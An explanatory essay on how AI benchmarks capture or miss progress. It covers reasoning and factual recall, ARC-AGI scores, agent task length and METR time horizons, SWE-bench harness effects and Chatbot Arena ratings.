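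Most of the questions need no calculation, but reasoning may still raise scores by helping a model recall facts. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models whose reasoning can be switched on and off, so that the stored knowledge was the same in both cases. The models answered simple factual questions without a search engine, and all three recalled more facts with reasoning on. Questions labelled as needing reasoning or several steps didn't benefit noticeably more than the others, so the models weren't just breaking hard questions into easier ones.

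The researchers found two mechanisms. The first is that the model can apparently use the extra processing that goes into each additional piece of text, whatever the text is. When they replaced the model's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. The second is that the model writes down related facts, which make the right answer easier to retrieve, much as thinking about a holiday can bring back the name of the hotel. But when the model invents one of these facts, its final answer is more likely to be false.

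*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. Thinking raised the recall of Google's Gemini 3 Pro by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 points for popular ones. Models trained to reason could recover 40–65% of facts they had stored but couldn't produce directly, but only 5–15% of facts they hadn't stored.

These results seem to conflict with *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025). Zhao, Hooi and Ng gave 14 reasoning models progressively more time to think about factual questions, and most didn't consistently become more accurate. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as much text and did no better. Some models gave more false answers when they thought longer. GPT-5 mini's rate of false answers rose by more than 15 points on one test. In most of the models that gave more false answers, the new ones came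 largely from questions the models had previously declined to answer.

But the two sets of experiments made different comparisons. Gekhman and colleagues compared some reasoning with none, while Zhao and colleagues compared more reasoning with less and say that turning it on can still help. Initial reasoning helps a model retrieve facts it has learned but can't produce immediately, and further reasoning retrieves few more.

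Zhao and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that thinking for longer can't add information, because the model is only reprocessing what it learned in training. Someone's birthday, for example, is an arbitrary fact that nobody can work out from the question. But a mathematics question determines its answer, so more thinking can bring the model closer to it. This is why o1's AIME score kept climbing as OpenAI let it think for longer.

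This kind of recall probably helps even less on MMLU than on the tests in these experiments. MMLU's questions mostly cover textbook material, and the right answer is always among the options, so the model has to recognise it rather than produce it.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) describes a model that, by contrast, came from scaling up pretraining and answers "without reasoning". According to The Decoder, GPT-4.5 scored 62.5% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions with no answer options, against 38.2% for GPT-4o. On a multilingual version of MMLU, it scored 85.1%, against 81.5% for GPT-4o and 81.1% for o3-mini, a small reasoning model. In log-odds, its gain over GPT-4o was about 1.0 on SimpleQA and 0.3 on the multilingual MMLU. So by early 2025, extra knowledge wasn't raising scores on this kind of test much either, presumably because most of the knowledge GPT-4.5 had gained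 was more obscure than anything the questions cover.

### Reasoning gains measured in computing power

A point on AIME isn't equivalent to a point on GPQA, so it's hard to say how much reasoning improved models overall. One solution is to convert scores into the computing power developers would have needed to reach them by the older method of bigger training runs. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) defined a measure for this, called the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with computing power C reaches some score thanks to a new technique, and a model without the technique would need C′ to match it, the gain is C′/C.

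In 2025 Epoch AI estimated how much computing power it would take to train a GPT model that matched the reasoning model o1. It plotted the test scores of OpenAI's GPT models against the computing power used to train them, fitted an S-shaped curve, and found the point on the curve that matched o1's score. For GPQA, that point was at about nine times the computing power used to train GPT-4o, even though the reasoning training itself probably added less than 20% to the cost of training.

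The gain varied a lot between tests. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its largest thinking allowance, the gain was four times as high on a mock version of AIME as on GPQA. Epoch AI's estimates of the gain for Claude models ranged from 1 (no gain) to 100, with a central estimate of around 10.

These numbers are very rough. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether o1 was built from GPT-4o, and Epoch AI had to guess that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was essentially Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training. Each curve is based on a handful of models, some of which may have been trained on the test questions. The estimates also combine the effects of reasoning training and of writing much longer answers, which seemed to contribute about equally for Claude. I would trust the differences between tests more than the "nine times" figure, because many of these problems affect every test similarly.

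Epoch AI also compared the average scores of reasoning models and their non-reasoning counterparts on every benchmark in its collection. The reasoning models did essentially no better on about 10% of the benchmarks, but scored more than five points higher on most of the others.

Scores hardly moved on GeoBench, in which a model guesses the latitude and longitude where a photograph was taken, or on Lech Mazur's creative-writing benchmark. In OpenAI's own trial, human raters also didn't prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o for some writing tasks.

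Epoch AI suggests that the gain from reasoning depends on how easily a developer can check an answer. Reinforcement learning needs a way to decide which answers to reward, and a program can check the answer to a mathematics problem but can't easily judge the quality of a story. GeoBench scores may depend more on how well a model handles images. But both explanations have exceptions. Reasoning models do well on AidanBench, which asks for creative, open-ended answers, and on VPCT, which uses images. Epoch AI concludes that it's hard to predict how much reasoning will help on a given test.

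The 10% figure also limits how much we can blame on insensitive tests. Most of the benchmarks in the collection showed a gain when reasoning models arrived, so anyone who looked at a broad enough selection would have noticed. But the share with no gain could be well above 10% among everyday uses of AI, because Epoch AI picks benchmarks that it thinks matter for AI progress or the economy, and benchmarks in general tend to use questions with checkable answers, where reasoning training improves performance most.

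### ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning test that o1-preview hardly cracked

If a shortage of reasoning questions had been the only problem, scores on a test made entirely of reasoning puzzles should have jumped as soon as reasoning models arrived. ARC-AGI-1 is such a test. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require very little knowledge, and most people find them fairly easy.

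The day after OpenAI's announcement, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that o1-preview scored 18% on a partly private set of puzzles, compared with 5% for GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no comparable reasoning training, had scored 14% in about a tenth of the time.

The gain from GPT-4o to o1-preview was larger than it looked. It was 1.4 in log-odds, more than the 1.0 that o1-preview gained on GPQA. It looked small because both scores were near the bottom of the scale, where even a sizeable gain in log-odds adds few points. But it's awkward that an ordinary model came so close.

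ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, argued that o1 had learned to reuse patterns of reasoning that were common in its training. This would help it much more in competition mathematics, where similar methods recur, than on puzzles that each need a new idea. ARC Prize's explanation was an educated guess, because OpenAI had said little about how it trained o1.

Three months later, o3 appeared to overcome the problem. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that o3 scored 75.7% on the same set with six attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. ARC Prize called the result a breakthrough in adapting to new tasks and said that making GPT-4 bigger could not have produced it.

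There are two reasons to discount the score somewhat. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the test's public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with. The model also cost much more than people, who would do the puzzles for roughly $5 each. ARC Prize later estimated that the cheaper run cost about $26 per puzzle and the other $4,560.

Using a lot of computation can raise ARC-AGI-1 scores without reasoning training. Ryan Greenblatt, a competitor, reached 43% with GPT-4o by having it write 2,048 candidate programs for each puzzle and testing them against that puzzle's examples.

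The version of o3 that OpenAI released to the public in April 2025 is a fairer test. It was a different model that used less computing power, and OpenAI hadn't trained it directly on the puzzles, though its training data probably included some of them from the web. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports scores of 41% on the low setting and 53% on the medium one. Both are well below 87.5%, but still eight to ten times GPT-4o's score.

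The models in between suggest a steep climb more than a single leap. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* quotes a list by Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, in which o1-preview has 21%, the full o1 32%, o1 Pro about 50% and o3 76% or 87%. (The list mixes two sets of puzzles. In ARC Prize's own results, 21% is o1-preview's score on the public set, while GPT-4o's 5%, which Knoop also lists, is from the partly private one.)

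In terms of the formula, reasoning questions made up close to 100% of ARC-AGI-1 all along, but models differed in how much they improved on them. A model can get much better at one kind of reasoning and only a little better at another, so a low score on a reasoning test may accurately reflect what the model can't yet do. A test can also miss an improvement because its questions are too hard. The public o3 scored under 3% on both settings when ARC Prize ran it on ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format as ARC-AGI-1 but harder puzzles.

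## Why can question-and-answer tests not show what an agent can do?

AIME and ARC-AGI-1 demand far more reasoning than MMLU, but on all three a model's work ends when it gives an answer. An agent has to keep working after its first output, and a model can be good at answering questions without being good at the rest of the job. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes how METR, the organisation that compared AI agents with human experts, tried o1 on software tasks. The model had beaten GPT-4o by 65 points on AIME, but it seemed to struggle with using tools, responding to feedback and "generally acting as an agent", so METR gave it a slightly different harness from the other models.

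### What a single reply leaves out

In a post about SWE-bench, a software-repair test, Anthropic describes a repair by one of its models. The model looked through the project's files, wrote a short script to reproduce the bug, and ran it to confirm that the bug occurred. It then edited the source code and ran the script again to check whether the bug was gone. This repair took 12 steps, and some other runs took more than 100 turns.

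HumanEval's short coding exercises require none of this. The checks run only after the model has finished, so it never sees an error and tries again. A test of this kind leaves out at least four things:

- Tools. An agent has to choose a command, write it correctly and make sense of the output. Anthropic found that its models sometimes got file paths wrong after moving to another folder, a mistake no model can make when the code is already in the prompt.
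- A changing environment. Every edit alters the program that the agent's next command will run. In TAU-bench, a customer-service test, the agent also has to deal with a simulated customer who answers back.
- Recovery from errors. An agent can notice that an edit has failed and try something else, or it can repeat the same failed command until it runs out of room.
- Length. A model that gets one question right may still fail a task that needs fifty correct actions.

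An agent's score also depends on how long the evaluator lets it work. OSWorld tests whether a model can operate a computer from screenshots, and people complete about 72% of its tasks. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* of October 2024 reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 14.9% with the standard limit of 15 steps, and 22% when it was allowed up to 50 steps and given a better prompt.

The scoring rule can also differ. HumanEval's pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts works, which makes sense if a programmer can check them all and keep the best. TAU-bench uses pass^k, the chance that all k attempts work, which is closer to what an airline would want from a system that changes bookings.

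### Fifty steps in a row

Suppose a task has n steps, an agent gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of finishing is then pⁿ. If a new model raises p from 95% to 99%, it gains four percentage points on a test of single steps. On a 50-step task, its success rate rises from about 8% (0.95⁵⁰) to about 61% (0.99⁵⁰).

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this round to find the number of steps, H, at which the success rate falls to some chosen level s:

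H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Success per step | Success on a 50-step task | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 7 |
| 95% | 8% | 14 |
| 99% | 61% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 78% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 693 |

When the success rate per step, p, is close to 1, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task an agent can finish half the time. But each successive halving is harder to see on a test of single steps, because it raises the score by less. Going from two steps to four takes a rise from 71% to 84% per step, whereas going from 32 steps to 64 takes a rise from 97.9% to 98.9%. Sinha and colleagues therefore argue that short tests can give an "illusion of slowing progress". The length of task an agent can finish can keep growing exponentially even as the gains per step shrink.

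A large enough question-and-answer test could detect such small gains, but in practice the noise is too great. On a test of 1,000 questions, an improvement from 99% to 99.5% means five more right answers, and the standard error of that difference is about four. Faulty questions make the gain even harder to detect. By Gema and colleagues' estimate, they are over ten times as common on MMLU as the mistakes that separate a score of 99% from one of 99.5%.

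Sinha and colleagues also ran an experiment in which length was almost the only difficulty. They gave models a list of common words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. The model needed no outside knowledge and no plan of its own. Five of the seven open models they tried were almost perfect on the first turn, so a test of that turn alone would have barely distinguished those five. But the success rate of even the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns, and the larger models lasted considerably longer than the smaller ones.

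### When the steps are not independent

Sinha and colleagues use the formula only as an illustration, because real agents depart from it in both directions.

One mistake can lead to another. In the running-total experiment, the models became less accurate from turn to turn. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, which they attribute to the length of the text. Accuracy fell further as they planted more errors. Their explanation is that models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a text full of mistakes may be another mistake.

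Making the models bigger didn't solve this problem, but reasoning models didn't have it. They could also carry out many more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't complete even four steps when it answered directly, while R1, its reasoning counterpart, completed over 100 and GPT-5 over 2,100.

Agents can also do better than the formula predicts, because they can correct their own mistakes. If an agent notices and repairs a share r of its errors, its effective success rate per step is p + (1 − p)r. With p at 95% and r at 80%, that comes to 99%. An agent that makes as many mistakes as its predecessor but fixes four out of five of them would therefore complete the 50-step task 61% of the time instead of 8%, yet score the same on a test that grades only the first reply.

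Some evidence suggests that models did improve in this way. Kwa and colleagues sorted 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 agent and 32 by an o1 agent according to what went wrong. GPT-4 got stuck repeating a failed action in 12 of its runs, and o1 in only two. However, o1 gave up too early in 16 runs, compared with eight for GPT-4. The two sets of failures aren't strictly comparable, because o1 solved more of the easy tasks and so failed on harder ones.

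Errors also cluster by task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Ruiqi Zhao, 2026) cites Nguyen and Fithian's analysis of METR's data on repeated attempts by the same model at the same task. The attempts either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

This makes average success fall more slowly with length than the formula implies. Suppose an agent gets 99.9% of steps right on half of its tasks and 90% on the other half. It will finish 67% of ten-step tasks. If we used that result to predict its success on fifty-step tasks, assuming all tasks were equally hard, we would get 13%. The true figure is 48%, almost all of it from the easier half. The 8% and 61% therefore illustrate how small gains can compound, but they are not suitable for forecasting a real agent's score.

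### METR's time horizon

Steps are an awkward unit for measuring real work because two agents may divide the same job differently. METR measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it.

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. Sixty-six of them are single decisions that take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Most of the others take from about a minute to many hours. Fixing the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up trading software takes eight hours.

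METR got these times by having professionals do the tasks. Specialists in software, machine learning or cybersecurity did the longer ones. They had about five years' experience on average and earned bonuses for finishing successfully and quickly. For most tasks, METR used the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. It had to estimate the times for 21 tasks.

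Each model then attempted each task about eight times, with almost the same harness for every model. METR counted each attempt as a success or a failure. Where a task had a graded score, the pass mark was a level of human performance. Finally, METR fitted a curve for each model:

P(success) = σ( β · (log h − log t) ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here t is the human time for a task, and h and β are numbers fitted to the model's results. The curve starts near 100% for very short tasks and falls towards zero for very long ones, and β controls how steeply it falls. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and σ(0) is one half, so the curve crosses 50% at h, which is the model's 50% time horizon.

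Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Its 80% horizon, where the same curve crosses 80%, was about 15 minutes. With natural logarithms, these two points give a β of almost exactly 1, so the formula simplifies to h/(h + t). The predicted success rate is 59/(59 + 240), or about 20%, for a task that takes a person four hours, and 92% for one that takes five minutes.

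The 59 minutes are a person's time, and the model may work faster or slower. The figure also doesn't mean that Claude 3.7 Sonnet can do every task that takes a person under an hour. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the method correctly, but it is easy to misread this way because it introduces the measure as the longest task a model can complete. The horizon also depends on which people METR timed. On a few issues from METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers, and the agents' results matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers'.

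The time humans took on a task was a good guide to its difficulty. The logarithm of that time accounted for about 83% of the variation in average success between tasks. There was also a jump in success rates at about one minute, where METR's single-step questions give way to tasks that an agent must carry out. Unlike a percentage, a horizon in minutes has no maximum, so the same scale can cover both GPT-2 and o1, as long as METR has tasks that are long enough.

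Agents' 80% horizons tend to be shorter, relative to their 50% horizons, than a steady risk of failure would predict. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of human work. Its 50% horizon would then be a half-life, like that of a radioactive atom, and its 80% horizon would be about a third as long. The 80% horizon was a quarter as long for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Kwa and colleagues put the typical figure at about a fifth.

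Zhao quotes Ord's later view that an agent's risk of failure probably declines as a task goes on, and shows that the curve can't establish this. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same curve as a risk that declines within each task. Zhao used repeated runs of the same tasks to tell these apart. For five leading models in METR's original data, the results counted against a constant or declining risk, though only under assumptions that the data can't verify. In a later version of the data, the answer depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

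### SWE-bench from 2% to 72%

In 2024, the most conspicuous rise in scores on work for agents was on SWE-bench, where Claude 2 had scored 1.96% in October 2023. That first experiment was closer to a question-and-answer test than to a test of agents, because the model wrote a single edit from files that a keyword search had chosen. At one of the search settings that Jimenez and colleagues examined, the search found none of the files that needed changing in almost half of the cases, and the model had little chance in those cases because it couldn't look for the files itself.

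Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025) gives the top score on SWE-bench as 4.4% in 2023 and 71.7% in 2024. Lovely gives nearly the same figures, but for SWE-bench Verified. The difference matters because Verified is an easier test. Verified didn't exist until August 2024, so if the 4.4% is a Verified score, someone calculated it afterwards.

OpenAI created Verified with the original researchers because some of the tasks were unfair. One task was based on a report that a popular machine-learning library ignored one of its own settings. To pass, a model had to make the library display an exact warning message that the report never mentioned. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 tasks, three to a task. The review removed 68.3% of the tasks, probably including some good ones, and 500 of the rest became the new test.

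GPT-4o scored 16% on the original test and 33.2% on Verified with the same harness. Verified contained more easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as we'd expect if the reviewers had removed impossible ones. Changing the test roughly doubled the score, which would be enough to explain the difference between 1.96% and 4.4%. Comparing 1.96% with 72% is therefore misleading, although the rise from 4.4% to about 72% is still very large.

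### Better models or better harnesses?

Some of that rise came from the harness, the software around the model. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller and easier selection, OpenAI found that GPT-4's scores ranged from 2.7% with an early search-based harness to 28.3% with a more elaborate one called CodeR. Epoch AI considers the harness as important to a SWE-bench Verified score as the model's underlying ability. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that models' scores rose significantly after it upgraded its harness, test environments and limits in February 2026.

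Running several models in one harness is the best way to isolate the models' effect on the score. Jimenez and colleagues did this with their original keyword search, and Claude 3 Opus scored 3.79% against 1.97% for Claude 2. GPT-4 Turbo scored 1.31%, even though it was newer than Claude 2.

Anthropic made a similar comparison with an agent. Its simple harness gave the model a prompt, a tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files, and let the model decide what to do next. With the same harness, Claude 3 Opus scored 22.2% on SWE-bench Verified, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.4%, and the October version scored 49.0%.

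These results suggest, very roughly, that better models contributed more to the rise in scores than the harness did, though both contributed a lot. Claude 3 Opus's score of 3.79% would be about 8% on Verified if changing the test doubled it, as it did for GPT-4o. The model scored 22.2% in Anthropic's harness, nearly three times as high, and we can attribute that increase to the harness. Better models nearly doubled the score in the old set-up, from Claude 2 to Claude 3 Opus, and more than doubled it in the new one, a fourfold increase altogether.

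The two contributions aren't quite separate. A tool for running commands is of little use to a model that can't learn from the output, and a good enough model doesn't need an elaborate harness. By July 2025, SWE-bench reported a score of 65% on Verified for mini-SWE-agent, a harness of about 100 lines of Python. SWE-bench now also has a separate comparison that runs every model in that minimal harness, so that people can compare the models themselves.

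None of these comparisons reaches 71.7%, and Stanford HAI doesn't name the model or harness behind that score. But the comparisons show that harnesses alone don't explain the rise.

### Two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The June and October versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet are especially useful for comparing the two kinds of test because they had the same name, price and speed, and their training data ended in the same month. The scores below come from Anthropic's addendum. The last column uses log-odds to account for how close each score already was to 100%.

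| Test | June 2024 | October 2024 | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, answer only | 88.7 | 88.7 | 0.0 |
| MMLU, with written steps | 90.4 | 90.5 | 0.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.4 | 65.0 | 0.2 |
| HumanEval | 92.0 | 93.7 | 0.3 |
| MATH | 71.1 | 78.3 | 0.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 9.6 | 16.0 | 0.6 |
| TAU-bench, retail | 62.6 | 69.2 | 0.3 |
| TAU-bench, airline | 36.0 | 46.0 | 0.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 33.4 | 49.0 | 0.7 |

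The new version scored about the same as the old one on MMLU, so anyone who followed only that test would have seen no improvement. On HumanEval it solved about three more of the 164 exercises, which could easily be luck. On SWE-bench Verified it solved 78 more of the 500 problems, a difference about five times its standard error.

The model also improved at math. The gain on AIME was nearly as large in log-odds, although the test has so few questions that the figure is rough. MATH scores rose too, with log-odds gains at least as large as those on TAU-bench. Anthropic had evidently improved the model's reasoning as well as its ability to act.

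Two things could have exaggerated the SWE-bench gain. First, Anthropic had optimised the harness for the October version, so the June version might have done better in one designed for it. But the October version also did better on Anthropic's private test of coding agents, which the company had defined when it released the June version, solving 78% of the problems against 64%. Second, a model may have seen the fixes during training, since they are public. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives this as one reason OpenAI stopped using the benchmark. It is a less likely explanation for the difference between the two Sonnets because their training data ends on the same date, although Anthropic could still have changed what it trained the model on.

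Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model that Anthropic announced at the same time, scored well below the June Sonnet on MMLU (77.6% against 88.7%) and GPQA (41.6% against 59.4%), and slightly below it on HumanEval. Yet Haiku scored higher on SWE-bench Verified (40.6% against 33.4%) and on Anthropic's private coding test. A ceiling can narrow the gap between two models' scores, but it can't explain why the weaker software agent scored 11 points higher on MMLU. Haiku was still well behind the June Sonnet on TAU-bench's retail and airline tasks, so its advantage in repairing software didn't extend to customer service.

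Whether o1-preview or the October Sonnet ranks higher also depends on the kind of test. OpenAI's o1-preview was far ahead on AIME, with 44.6% against 16.0%, and was ahead on GPQA too. But Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) reports a higher score for Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified. That comparison is weaker evidence than the one between Anthropic's own models, because the announcement doesn't say what harness o1-preview used. A different run of the October Sonnet, on Princeton's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard, scored only 38.0%, 11 points below Anthropic's published score.

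## What do people's votes between chatbots miss?

Chatbot Arena is a free website where visitors write their own prompts and vote on the answers. Researchers at UC Berkeley launched it in April 2023 and later renamed it LMArena. Its prompts can get harder as models improve, whereas tests with fixed questions go out of date. Even so, a large gain on hard prompts can barely affect the overall ranking, for much the same reason as on MMLU.

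### From votes to ratings

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a site where visitors compare chatbots. A visitor types a prompt, and two models answer it side by side, with their names hidden until after the vote. The visitor can continue the conversation or vote for one of the answers, a tie, or "both are bad". The researchers asked for comparisons because so many different people would never apply the same marking scheme. About 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes by January 2024. Contrary Research, which publishes reports on start-ups, puts the total at over 3.5 million votes by September 2025.

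To turn votes into a ranking, the site uses a statistical model called Bradley–Terry. Each AI model gets a rating R, and the chance that model A beats model B depends on the difference between their ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The software chooses the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. (Chiang and colleagues write the formula with e instead of 10 and without the 400, which only changes the units.) If A wins a share p of its votes against B, we can also work backwards to the difference in ratings:

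R_A − R_B = 400 · log₁₀( p/(1 − p) )

Ratings express log-odds on a different scale, where an increase of 1 in the natural log-odds of winning equals about 174 points. A model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of the time.

Suppose a new reasoning model competes with an older model, and one prompt in ten needs hard reasoning. The new model wins 80% of the votes on those prompts and half of the votes on the rest. Its overall share is

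0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.53

which gives it a lead of about 21 points. On the hard prompts alone, it would lead by about 241.

Ratings have no maximum, so Marcus's worry about a ceiling doesn't apply here, but prompts that both models answer equally well limit how large a lead either can gain. Even if the new model won every vote on the hard prompts, it would win only 55% of votes overall and lead by 35 points. A small disadvantage on the easy prompts could also remove most of its lead. If it won 47% of those votes instead of 50% because voters liked its style a little less, its 21-point lead would shrink to two points.

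The 10% in this example is invented, and the true share of hard prompts depends on how we define "hard". Coding prompts are easier to count, and they made up 19% of 1.5 million votes, according to a 2024 poster by Chiang and colleagues. A model that won 80% of the coding votes and half of the others would lead by about 40 rating points.

### Did voters notice o1-preview?

OpenAI showed human trainers unlabelled answers from o1-preview and GPT-4o to challenging, open-ended prompts and asked which they preferred. The trainers chose o1-preview by a large margin for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some language tasks. According to *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, they preferred GPT-4o's answers to requests for personal writing.

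Arena's visitors noticed the change too. Scale, a company that runs its own AI leaderboards, reports that o1-preview went to the top of the overall ranking with 1,355 points, against 1,324 for the latest GPT-4o. The Decoder reports in *Chatbot Arena: OpenAI o1-preview and o1-mini beat the competition* that it also came first in every category, but warns that it had just under 3,000 votes. The margin of error with that many votes is roughly 12 points either way, so the 31-point lead over GPT-4o probably wasn't luck.

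Still, a 31-point lead means winning only about 54% of votes, a modest advantage for a model that scored almost five times as high as GPT-4o on AIME. As with the MMLU total, the lead could come from a slight improvement on every prompt or a large one on a few. For example, a model would also win about 54% overall if it won 72% of the votes on a fifth of the prompts and half the votes on the rest. The category scores suggest a bit of both. In mathematics, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini both scored over 1,360, well above every other model, but o1-preview also ranked first in other categories.

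By January 2025 the rankings differed much more clearly between categories. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) lists an experimental Gemini model from Google first overall, a November update of GPT-4o second, and the full o1 only fifth. In mathematics, however, the three o1 models took the first three places, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, another reasoning model, came fourth. Someone who followed only the overall ranking could have concluded that reasoning models had no particular advantage over ordinary chatbots.

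Voters also respond to how a model writes. Stanford HAI gives an example from Arena-Hard-Auto, a test in which GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's answers to 500 difficult Arena prompts with those of an older GPT-4. o1-preview scored 90.4 and the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 85.2. After the scores were adjusted for style features such as length and formatting, Sonnet led by 86.4 to 81.7. We can't apply the same correction to Arena's human votes, because the judge in this test was an AI model and over half of the questions were about coding. But the result suggests that o1-preview's lead on Arena may have come partly from its style.

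Companies can exploit these preferences. In April 2025, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that a version of its Llama 4 model on the site was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies had unequal access to Arena's data, which encouraged them to overfit their models to the site. Arena ratings can therefore miss a gain in reasoning and show a gain that would not help anyone with a difficult task.

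### The shrinking gap between first and tenth place

According to Stanford HAI, the gap between the top and tenth models' ratings fell from 11.9% in the previous year's report to 5.4% by early 2025. The gap between the top two fell from 4.9% to 0.7%.

These percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 to every rating would cut the 5.4% to about 3% without changing any predicted votes. Win rates are easier to understand. Stanford HAI put the top rating at 1,385 in February 2025, so a 5.4% gap is a little over 70 points, and the top model would beat the tenth about 60% of the time. If the top rating was about 1,250 a year earlier, the 11.9% gap would have been roughly 140 points, for a win rate of 69%, so the gap did shrink by about half in points.

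One explanation is that the models had become more alike in ability. Stanford HAI takes this view and calls the frontier "increasingly competitive". Scientific American also reported the finding as a sign that no one firm was pulling ahead. Tests with right answers provide some support. Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2024, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 31.6 points to 3.7 on HumanEval and from 24.3 to 1.6 on MATH. But the leading models were nearing the maximum score on both tests, which would have narrowed the gap anyway. On MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images where the best score was still only 78%, the gap fell from 13.5 points to 8.1. The difference in ability therefore seems to have shrunk, but by less than the HumanEval and MATH scores suggest.

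The ranking had also become more crowded. Arena had compared a little over 50 models by January 2024 and more than 180 by early 2025, and the top ten tend to be closer together when there are more models. Eight of the top ten in January 2025 came from OpenAI or Google, so the gap between first and tenth was largely between versions of two companies' products.

The other explanation is that most visitors' prompts were too easy to separate the best models. Chiang and colleagues had found the prompts varied and hard enough to distinguish between the models of early 2024. By the end of the year, though, models that were close together on Arena could score very differently on harder tasks. In Stanford HAI's January ranking, o1-preview was sixth and a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro was tenth. On Blocksworld, a planning test in which the model works out how to rearrange stacks of blocks, o1-preview solved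 97.8% of the problems, Gemini 1.5 Pro 23.8% and GPT-4o 35.5%.

Even better evidence comes from an October 2025 copy of LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview*, which lists Gemini 2.5 Pro at the top of the text ranking with 1,451 points. A March version of GPT-4o, which had no reasoning training, had 1,440. By the formula, voters would have preferred Gemini, the newer reasoning model, only about 52% of the time. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI built by scaling up pretraining, had 1,441 and shared first place with Gemini and two Claude models using extended thinking.

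The voters may have been right, since the two models may be about equally good at writing a birthday message or explaining a mortgage. The ratings are decent evidence that the leading models had become about equally good at the kinds of prompts people bring to the site, but poor evidence that the same was true of harder work.

The leaders were also close together in 2026. In March, Anthropic was rated 1,503, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481 (Stanford HAI, 2026). Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI corresponds to winning 53% of votes, almost exactly as in the invented example. That margin could mean that the two companies were nearly equal on everything, or that one was far ahead on a tenth of the prompts.

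### Voters who become harder to please

Comparing two answers also doesn't show whether either is any good. The "both are bad" button comes closest to measuring that. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* that voters pressed it in 19.4% of contests in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. On this measure, people were no more satisfied with AI after 15 months of new models.

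The models had improved a great deal over that period, though. Using the votes between models, the researchers estimated that a typical model from August 2024 would score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023, which is a lead of about 220 points. (This says little about the best models, because GPT-4 was already available in May 2023 and the average model was much weaker.)

To find out why satisfaction stayed flat, Chen and colleagues looked at 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that had not changed. In the 14 pairs that appeared often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, and it rose in every pair. People found answers from the same models less acceptable than before. In 2024, the stronger model in a pair kept winning the same share of the votes that had a winner. If people had simply become careless, that share should have drifted towards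 one half.

A change in who was voting can't fully explain the rise, since the same voters became harsher over time. (The researchers identified voters by network address, which several people can share.) Newcomers in 2024 were also harsher from their first recorded vote than newcomers in 2023, presumably because they had already used better chatbots elsewhere.

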